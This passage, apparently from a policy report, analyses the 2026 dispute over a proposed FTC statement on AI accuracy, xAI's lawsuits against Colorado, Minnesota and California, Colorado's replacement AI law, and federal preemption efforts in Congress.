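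EPIC adds that algorithmic discrimination may itself violate Section 5 as an unfair practice. In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC found that the company's facial recognition system had substantially harmed consumers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people. The FTC could reply that a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, and that not every unequal result meets that test. Even so, the Rite Aid case makes it harder to argue that state anti-discrimination rules are contrary to the purpose of Section 5.

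### Would the government become the judge of truth?

Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government would be making itself the "arbiter of truth". Their organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), develops this objection in joint comments with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, arguing that no unaltered model exists for the FTC to use as a neutral baseline. Developers make choices throughout, both when they first train a language model on a large body of text and when they then use human preferences and other methods to make it useful.

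The groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for some systems, such as a medical classifier tested on cases with known diagnoses. Its meaning is less clear for a system that evaluates job applications. They think accuracy makes little sense as a measure of a chatbot's overall behavior, although individual facts in its answers can be right or wrong.

The FTC can answer that it would compare a company's conduct with its promises, without deciding what is true. This works in some cases, such as when a developer promises impartial shopping advice but secretly trains its chatbot to favor a sponsor. The FTC could then prove deception from the company's own records. Szóka and colleagues agree that such hidden advertising can be deceptive.

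The answer is much less convincing for political or historical questions. The FTC would need a view of what counts as an objective answer to decide whether a company broke a promise to be objective. The agency admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". In 2004 its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself.

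Critics also see the FTC's examples as singling out one side of a political dispute. Besides "historical injustices", the FTC warns about companies that put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a future commission could use the same theory against answers about climate science or vaccine safety.

### Are AI outputs protected speech?

Keith Fentonmiller's Techdirt essay *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) bases its First Amendment objection on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court gave video games full protection even though they are interactive and sold for profit. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated social media platforms' choices about what content to present as protected editorial judgment. Fentonmiller argues that developers make the same kind of choice when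 they shape a model's answers. Neither decision concerned a language model, so a court would have to extend them.

The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. This is a good argument when the case is about an advertisement, but most chatbot answers do not advertise anything, and Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC has no authority over noncommercial speech. They also criticize the FTC's claim that a company's motives are irrelevant, because courts consider economic motive when deciding whether speech is commercial.

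Szóka and colleagues cite *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2021) to illustrate the limit. The FTC had sued a publisher over a book of advice on type 2 diabetes. The court allowed claims about two misrepresentations in the book's advertising, but refused to make the publisher support the book's medical theories with scientific evidence. By analogy, the FTC could challenge a chatbot's false advertising more easily than the views in its answers.

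The ACLU (2026) takes a less sweeping position and says that some uses of AI are protected speech and others are not. Rejecting a job applicant because of a score is quite different from publishing an opinion, so the First Amendment objection is probably weaker for hiring and lending tools than for chatbots.

Both kinds of case the FTC could bring therefore have drawbacks. Colorado's replacement law covers systems that influence important decisions such as hiring and lending. The FTC has a better answer to free speech objections in those cases, but disclosure removes most of the conflict with state law. Political answers from general chatbots raise the FTC's main concern, ideology, but they fall largely outside the Colorado law and have a much stronger claim to free speech protection.

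Requiring disclosure also raises a free speech problem. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a company's admission that it put ideology ahead of accuracy would be neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. They are more open to disclosure of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, because that text already exists. A notice that a hiring tool ignores employment gaps would also be fairly easy to defend, since it describes a specific feature.

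Some companies might struggle to write any acceptable notice. Fentonmiller's example is Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic worldview but also promises to tell users the truth. The FTC might decide that the promise cancels out the disclosure, even though Truthly's users presumably chose it for its religious answers.

### Supporters and partial supporters

Some critics of state AI laws also oppose the proposal. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, agree with the FTC that differing state laws burden companies and that Colorado went too far. Their organization, the R Street Institute, favors a national framework written by Congress. But they distinguish between a state forcing an ideology on a developer and a developer choosing one, which they consider the developer's constitutional right. They think the FTC would repeat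 Colorado's mistake, because officials would have to compare each model's stated values with its outputs.

The Cato Institute also credited the FTC with drawing attention to free speech problems in state laws, but urged it to use Section 5 with restraint.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, was more supportive. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal "an important step" and asks the FTC to go further. FDD wants AI companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by adversarial governments, such as China, Russia or Iran. It argues that this label would let users judge a source for themselves, without anyone having to rule on whether the information is true. This addresses part of the "arbiter of truth" objection, although someone would still have to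 decide which sources count. The comment supports the FTC's consumer protection theory but does not discuss whether federal law preempts state AI laws.

### What weight would a court give the statement?

Even a final policy statement would not bind companies, states or courts. The FTC Act distinguishes general statements of policy from rules that define unlawful practices. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Supreme Court said policy statements lack the force of law. Now that *Chevron* deference has ended, judges must also decide for themselves what Section 5 means.

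A judge could still find the FTC's reasoning persuasive. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court said that the weight given to an agency's view on preemption depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive that view is. The Court then declined to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that federal law preempted certain state lawsuits over drug labels.

The FTC's proposal would probably do poorly on all three. It offers no direct evidence of what consumers expect and little analysis of preemption. It also fits badly with the agency's refusal to investigate Fox News and with Ferguson's own record. Fentonmiller recalls that Ferguson, as a commissioner, dissented from a settlement with Rytr, an AI writing tool that he called "a product that helps people speak, quite literally". A final version with better evidence and detailed answers to the comments might be more persuasive.

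The FCC lost in court when it tried to enforce a policy statement against Comcast. It had issued the statement, on internet openness, in 2005, and three years later relied on its principles to order Comcast to change how it treated file-sharing traffic. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, holding that policy statements do not give an agency regulatory authority. The FTC is in a stronger position in one respect, because it can sue directly under Section 5. But it would have to prove that a particular company deceived consumers, and could not rely on the statement to do so.

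The statement may also be short-lived. The FTC had only two commissioners when it voted, both from the president's party. Fentonmiller notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the agency's statutory independence, so a future president could push the agency in the opposite direction.

The proposal could still influence companies before any case reaches court. An FTC investigation is expensive, and EPIC warns that the threat of one may discourage companies from following state laws. But dropping a safeguard that a state requires would be risky, because the state could still enforce its law, and the company would have to persuade a judge that federal law preempts it. Keeping the safeguard and clearly disclosing it would usually be safer.

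## How states and courts responded

Companies brought most of the 2026 lawsuits over state AI laws. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota, and the Justice Department supported the Colorado and Minnesota challenges. By early December no court had ruled on a federal agency's claim that federal law preempts a state AI law. Colorado replaced its AI Act, which the order had singled out, while other legislatures kept passing AI laws.

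### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the Colorado AI Act was due to take effect. It asked the federal district court in Colorado to declare the Act unconstitutional and stop Weiser from enforcing it against the company.

xAI made six constitutional claims in its complaint (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*). It said the Act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also argued that the Act regulates businesses outside Colorado, burdens interstate commerce, uses terms too vague to follow and denies equal protection (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Act exempted AI systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase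 diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI said this exemption wrote discrimination into law.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Domenico did not have to consider the strength of the government's arguments, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies is of general public importance, and Colorado did not object.

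In its complaint, the department relied on equal protection alone. It argued that the Act compels discrimination because a company liable for unequal results will adjust its system by race or sex until the results even out. It also argued that the diversity exemption authorizes discrimination.

The complaint partly answers Bullock's point that the Act covered only "unlawful" differences. Companies had to assess risks and correct their systems before any court had found anything unlawful, so a cautious company might treat every disparity as a possible violation. But the Act did not necessarily require anyone to treat people differently by race or sex. For example, an employer can reduce a disparity by ignoring employment gaps for every applicant. The government's argument would also threaten laws well beyond AI, since federal employment law has long prohibited some practices because of their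 unequal effects.

The complaint used neither of the specific grounds named in the order, which were preemption by federal regulations and interference with interstate commerce. A government win in Colorado would therefore not show that an agency can preempt a state AI law.

### The administration did go to court

According to the Colorado docket, by June 14 the United States had been a plaintiff for seven weeks in a suit against the state's AI law and had filed its own complaint. That day, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state's AI law. This is correct only in the sense that the government had joined a company's suit rather than starting its own.

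It is less clear whether the AI Litigation Task Force handled the case. The Justice Department (2026) did not mention the Task Force when it announced the intervention, but it quoted two officials, Harmeet Dhillon and Brett Shumate. Dhillon leads the Civil Rights Division, which is not listed as a member in the January memo that created the Task Force (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026), although the Attorney General can add others. Shumate leads the Civil Division, which is listed, and he repeated the order's complaint about false results almost word for word. Cooper and colleagues think the intervention could well be a product of the order, which seems likely.

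### The pause in enforcement

On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request to pause the case. Chung's order bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing violations of the Act that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The order also covers violations of any law that replaces the Act in the 2026 session. xAI does not have to request the injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law.

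Cooper and colleagues describe this as an agreement not to enforce the Act against xAI, but the order's text is not limited to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) likewise reported that the state would not enforce the law until the court ruled. Chung gave mainly practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and did not assess whether the Act was constitutional.

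### Colorado's replacement law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records a Senate committee hearing on May 5. The House passed the bill 57–6 on May 9, according to PPC Land (2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14.

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology". The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines this as technology that processes personal data and computes an output such as a prediction, ranking or score. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the law applies when such a tool "materially influence[s]" an important decision about a consumer.

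| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI that makes important decisions about people or is a substantial factor in them | Automated tools that materially influence such decisions |
| Main approach | Preventing algorithmic discrimination, with disclosure | Transparency, documentation and consumer rights |
| Bias audits | Required | Not required |
| Diversity exemption | Included | Dropped |
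| Contracts | No comparable rule | Voids clauses that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts involving the technology |
| Start date | June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Colorado kept the principle that people should know when software helps decide whether they get a job, a home or a loan. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, supporters said people should be able to learn which criteria were used and correct mistakes. The law also addresses discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of the new rule on indemnity.

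xAI's lawsuit is still open. Its docket, last updated on November 16, shows no injunction request, amended complaint or ruling on the merits, and the only activity since April is a lawyer's withdrawal in October. The government can no longer argue that Colorado's diversity exemption authorizes discrimination, because the exemption is gone. xAI will probably have to amend its complaint if it wants to challenge the new law, since a court has little reason to rule on the old law, which never took effect.

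The April order could still leave the new law unenforced for months after January 1. If Colorado adopted final rules on December 31, xAI could wait until January 28 to request an injunction. The state could then act only on violations that occurred more than two weeks after the court's ruling.

### Why Colorado rewrote the Act

The timing suggests federal pressure. Polis signed the new law three weeks after the Justice Department joined the suit, and the law omits the exemption that the department had attacked. On April 29, Cooper and colleagues had said the case might prompt new efforts to amend the Act.

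But work on a replacement began before the suit. According to Colorado House Democrats, a task force convened by the governor had spent six months developing a new framework, and the bill adopted many of its recommendations. Counting back from the House vote puts the start of that work around November 2025, five months before xAI sued and probably before Trump signed the order. The April 27 court order also mentioned legislation "replacing or amending" the Act, so the parties knew a new law was possible.

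Colorado officials had doubted the Act for even longer. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported that Polis had spent two years urging legislators to revise it. Weiser had also warned that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the technology sector. The Act's own sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News (2026).

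Industry's influence is harder to measure. The governor's task force tried to balance business and consumer interests, and supporters promoted the bill as not onerous for developers. But Polis and Weiser already shared some of the industry's concerns, so they might have supported similar changes without lobbying.

The state's own doubts about the Act and the approaching June 30 start date best explain why Colorado rewrote it when it did. Federal pressure may have affected the details or made the bill easier to pass. The most plausible example of federal influence is the removal of the diversity exemption, unless the governor's task force had already recommended dropping it.

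### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

The Justice Department played a smaller role in xAI's case against Minnesota. The state's HF 1606 bans "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a realistic nude image. Companies whose websites, apps or software let users make such images face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company objects that it could be liable for images it neither knew about nor intended.

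On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views without becoming a party. The department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

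A state law can go further than federal law without conflicting with it, so this argument does not establish preemption. The filing is also hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws that protect children. Minnesota says it passed the ban to combat a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with products like xAI's Grok Imagine. xAI says the tool has rigorous protections against creating sexualized images of real people.

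Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4, allowing Minnesota to fine companies while the suit continued (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). Frank found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, but he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claim. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). This was a significant setback for Minnesota, but the case was a company's free speech suit, and the court did not decide whether any agency can preempt state laws.

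xAI had less success in California, where it sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, a law requiring transparency about the data used to train AI. Cooper and colleagues reported that a district court refused to block the law and that xAI's appeal was pending in late April.

### Other lawsuits

No suit started by the AI Litigation Task Force itself had surfaced by early December. In November the Justice Department created another task force with a similar name but a different job. The new task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

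No state suit against the order had surfaced either. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases* tracks litigation between state attorneys general and the administration. Its entries for the second half of October 2026 cover disputes over immigration arrests, voter rolls and propane cylinders, but not the order. States may have had little to challenge so far. A state generally needs a concrete injury to sue in federal court, and without a Commerce list no state has lost money because of its AI laws.

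States have also acted against AI companies without new AI laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts on October 14. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, and relied on general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. The order targets state AI laws, so it is much less useful against suits like these.

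### State AI laws in 2026

States kept proposing AI laws after the order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told the Associated Press in a report carried by ABC News that by June legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. But many of the new bills were narrower, addressing specific uses of AI, after governors had vetoed or otherwise blocked several broad proposals, including some that would have held developers responsible for bias.

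Illinois went further than California and New York on the most advanced models. Its bill would require large developers to have protocols for preventing catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack, and to have an independent auditor check whether they follow them. The auditor could catch a company breaking its own protocols, but would not necessarily establish that the protocols were good enough. Legislators from both parties passed the bill almost unanimously, and in mid-June it was awaiting a decision from Governor JB Pritzker. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the federal threat, saying that Illinois is "pretty independent".

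A growing number of Republican-led and Democratic-led states also restricted how chatbots interact with people, especially children. These bills carried less risk of federal retaliation because of the White House's assurance about child protection laws, but they would probably have been popular without the order too.

Although the number of AI bills rose, fewer states seem to be enacting AI laws. Tech Policy Press counted 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by mid-2026, compared with 39 states passing such laws a year earlier. Both trends can occur together because most bills never become law and a few active legislatures can introduce a large number.

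Neither trend shows what effect the order had. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten missing states. A mid-year count also misses laws that governors sign in the summer and fall. The 109 laws can't safely be compared with the 145 reported for all of 2025, because the two counts may use different definitions of an AI law.

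The order may also have led legislators to drop bills or remove their toughest sections, which neither count would capture. Virginia's caution is some evidence of this. But interest in regulating AI was already growing, and governors were already blocking broad bills, so it is hard to know what states would have done without the order.

### Proposals in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the framework for Congress the order had requested. It called for a law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the administration's approach, along with protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.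 In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Key members of both parties harshly criticized the draft. The White House was also discussing a deal to limit some state AI laws in exchange for support on children's online safety, but there was no agreement or bill text as of June 12, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), also raised the question of how much power to leave the states. A November proposal would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Companies would then still face different requirements in different states, which the order was meant to end. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
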